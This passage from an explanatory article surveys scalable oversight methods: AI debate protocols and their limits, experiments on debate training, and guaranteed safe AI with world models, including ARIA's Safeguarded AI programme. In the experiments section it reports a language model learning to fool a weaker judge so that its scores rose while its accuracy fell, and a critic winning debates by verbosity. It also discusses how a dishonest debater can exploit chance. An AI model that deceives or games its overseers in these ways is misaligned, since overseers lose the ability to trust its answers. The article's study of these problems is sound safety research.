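Irving and colleagues offer these results as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to play perfectly. In a small experiment, they used an image classifier as the judge and showed it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier correctly identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels. When two programs chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, it picked the right digit 88.9% of the time.

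### What a single path leaves out

How well a debate works depends on the critic. In the vaccine example, a critic who opened with the closed bridge would lose, and the judge would approve a flawed plan. The critic can also raise an event that isn't in the table, such as customs officers seizing the vaccine, but only if it thinks of that event. A critic as capable as the planner may think of events that no person would, which gives debate an advantage over a list made by people. But the two debaters are often copies of the same model and may share a blind spot, as copies of KataGo did with rings.

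The judge also needs a way to settle the debaters' last disagreement. In the digit experiment, the programs could not lie about the pixels they revealed. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody reveals the coin. The manufacturer may have test results that settle whether the vaccine would survive nine hours without cooling, but nobody can look up how a foreign government would respond to a crisis that has not happened. A world model can predict the response, but then the debate depends on the model.

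Debate is also harder when a plan succeeds only with some probability. The widget plan succeeds 97% of the time, but a critic can always find a path on which a flawed widget goes out, which shows only that failure is possible. The debaters can argue about the probabilities instead. The defender can split 0.97 into 0.70 for sound widgets and 0.27 for flawed ones, and the critic can challenge whichever figure seems too high. Eventually the judge has to check a basic fact, such as how often the inspection misses a blemish, and this takes many inspections.

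A dishonest debater can also exploit chance. Getting heads on a single coin toss is unremarkable, but getting twenty heads in a row has a probability of about one in a million. A debater describing how a plan would unfold could similarly choose a plausible outcome at each step that suits their case, even though the whole sequence is very unlikely. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### Later debate protocols

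Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found a way to keep debaters from controlling chance outcomes. At each step, the defender states the probability of an outcome. Each debater then picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of the sum decides the outcome. If either debater picks at random, so is the result. A critic who thinks a stated probability is wrong can stop the debate, and the judge then samples that one step many times.

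The number of samples depends on how much a small error in the probabilities could change the final result, not on the length of the plan. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million samples even if errors do not grow at all, though such constants are rarely optimized in proofs like this. The judge must also be able to sample the step, which is impossible for something like a political crisis because nobody can repeat it to see how often it ends badly. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a review of research on caffeine and learning, the judge can ask more people whether a study is flawed.

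The protocol also removes the original proposal's unrealistic assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs only polynomial effort, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In return, the defender has to write out a complete argument that people could check in full given enough time.

In shorter arguments, a critic may know that something is wrong without being able to find the error. Suppose a defender claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The critic can use a quick test to show that the claim is false. The defender then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the critic would have to factor the number to find out which, and no publicly known method is fast enough for a number that large. Similarly,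 a defender could divide the claim that a plan is safe into claims about 1,000 groups of branches. The critic might have good evidence that the plan fails somewhere without knowing which group contains the failure.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task to only estimating the probability that each claim is true. The defender picks one of these estimates, says whether it is too high or too low, and earns points if that is right. If one claim in ten is false and neither side knows which, the critic can give each claim a 90% chance of being true, and the defender cannot reliably find a mistake in those estimates. The critic can therefore win without finding the flaw, using about as much computation as the defender. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem.

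An honest defender can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims have little effect on the conclusion. The guarantee against dishonest defenders also holds only on average over many questions, which is a weakness when people have to approve one important plan. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument that works on every individual question.

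In their example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose the defender says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a 26% chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim, and ten tries would miss them all about 5% of the time. If the defender says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn it, and a random pick has a 2% chance of finding that paper. Under the new protocol, the critic wins by showing that the argument is this sensitive to a single error.

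This is a problem for plans with strict safety rules. A rule that must never be broken is as sensitive as possible, because one bad branch violates it. If a defender splits the rule into claims about 1,000 groups of branches, a judge who picks a group at random may find the bad one only once in 1,000 tries. The judge then has to either reject the argument, even if the plan is safe, or hold about as many debates as there are groups. A requirement that the plan succeed on most branches is much easier to debate. The defender of a strict rule needs a different argument, such as a short proof that covers all the groups at once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use machine-checked proofs for exact claims and debate for the rest.

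Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgments as a black box, assuming nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answers to others.

### Experiments with debate

Training with debate has begun to work in practice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker model. When the weaker model judged the answers alone, the stronger model learned to fool it, so the stronger model's scores rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model with the correct answers.

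In early tests, the critic learned to write at great length, which impressed the judge, and it won almost every debate. A critic like this would make reviewers reject good plans as well as bad ones. Kenton and colleagues fixed the problem by limiting the critic to 150 words, but a subtle objection to a complicated plan may need more.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

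Debate also helps human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

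Oversight is harder when the overseen system is much more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the system is 400 points above its overseer on the chess-style Elo scale, and less often when the gap is larger.

The researchers could measure accuracy in these experiments because they already knew the right answers. Nobody will ever know the right answers for most branches of a real plan, because the events that would trigger those branches do not occur.

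### A proof relative to a world model

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the third proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that it meets a safety specification, relative to a world model. A separate verifier produces the guarantee, which can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. The verifier covers everything the world model allows, so nobody has to list the branches. SOTERIA's verifier and the safety proofs for ACAS X do this for narrow tasks, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend it to far more general ones.

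The reviewers have to trust the verifier, the specification and the world model, but they don't have to trust or understand the planner. The design also includes a fallback controller that takes over if observations contradict the world model while the system is running. Like other fallback actions, this helps only if the system detects the problem and can still reach safety.

Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, described an earlier version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft that is now largely out of date. In that version, a policy has to pass in every world model in a set, in the hope that one of them is close to reality. AI systems can help search for a proof, but they can affect only how long the checking takes, not whether its result is correct.

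If *m* is the chance that the inspection misses a blemish and *u* is the share of all widgets that have a flaw without a blemish, the widget plan succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3*m* − *u*. The plan's guarantee over a set of models is its lowest success probability under any model in the set.

| Misses (*m*) | Hidden flaws (*u*) | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 10% | none | 0.97 |
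| 5% to 20% | 0 to 5% | 0.89 |
| 0 to 100% | 0 to 20% | 0.50 |

With the ranges in the second row, the plan still meets the original requirement of 0.8, and the guarantee holds even if the engineers' estimates are somewhat wrong. With those in the third row, the guarantee is safer to rely on but too weak to be useful. A reader who summarised davidad's draft remarked that much of the work is finding a set wide enough to expose harmful policies and narrow enough to let useful ones pass. Widening the ranges also does not add new kinds of event, such as a camera returning no reading, which is missing from all three rows.

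### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, that the original plan of early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could have real economic impact in business- and safety-critical areas. One part of the programme was to build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, and another was to train specialised AI systems to use them. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) records that in June 2025 ARIA was looking for a single team to lead the second phase of the training work, with a budget of £18 million.

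ARIA then cancelled that part. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so funding better tools would achieve more than funding specialised systems. In 2026, Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a move towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and a plan to turn the tools into open software for others to use.

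The change suggests that the shortage of AI systems that can write formal proofs is becoming less of an obstacle, but it does not help in checking whether a world model is right.

### How much depends on the world model

The main criticism of guaranteed safe AI is that its guarantees depend mostly on the world model. A proof about a power grid or an epidemic is of little use if the model leaves out how people will react. Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to use, because errors in its observations, memory or predictions can spread into decisions.

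A capable planner makes this worse. If a model wrongly rates a few rare situations as good, a planner that searches for high-scoring plans may find exactly those situations. The reader who summarised davidad's draft raised this worry, noting that a system able to find a suitable policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem meant to constrain it.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model only has to include the effects that matter to the specification, and that where possible it should overestimate what might happen. The ACAS X proofs, for example, allow a pilot any acceleration within certain limits and need no theory of how pilots think. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond* (2026) adds that researchers can now learn world models from data and measure how much accuracy they lose by simplifying.

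The reply works well when people know which effects matter and can put limits on them, as engineers can with an aircraft's acceleration. Identifying the relevant effects of a new drug or a new institution is much harder, and an error measured on past data may be a poor guide to situations that only a new plan would create. A reviewer who cannot list a plan's branches may also be unable to identify what its world model has left out.

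Specifications raise a similar problem, since people are poor at judging long formal statements. davidad answers that people, helped by AI assistants, could review them piece by piece, as Google's programmers do with several billion lines of code. According to the draft, reading an assistant's explanation is no substitute for understanding the statement itself. The draft also aims for a set of conditions that would rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, which is more modest than a full account of what people want.

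Cybersecurity and microelectronics are sensible places for ARIA to start because people design the programs and chips, so the designs contain most of what a world model needs. An attacker may still use a route that the model leaves out, such as measuring how much power a chip draws.
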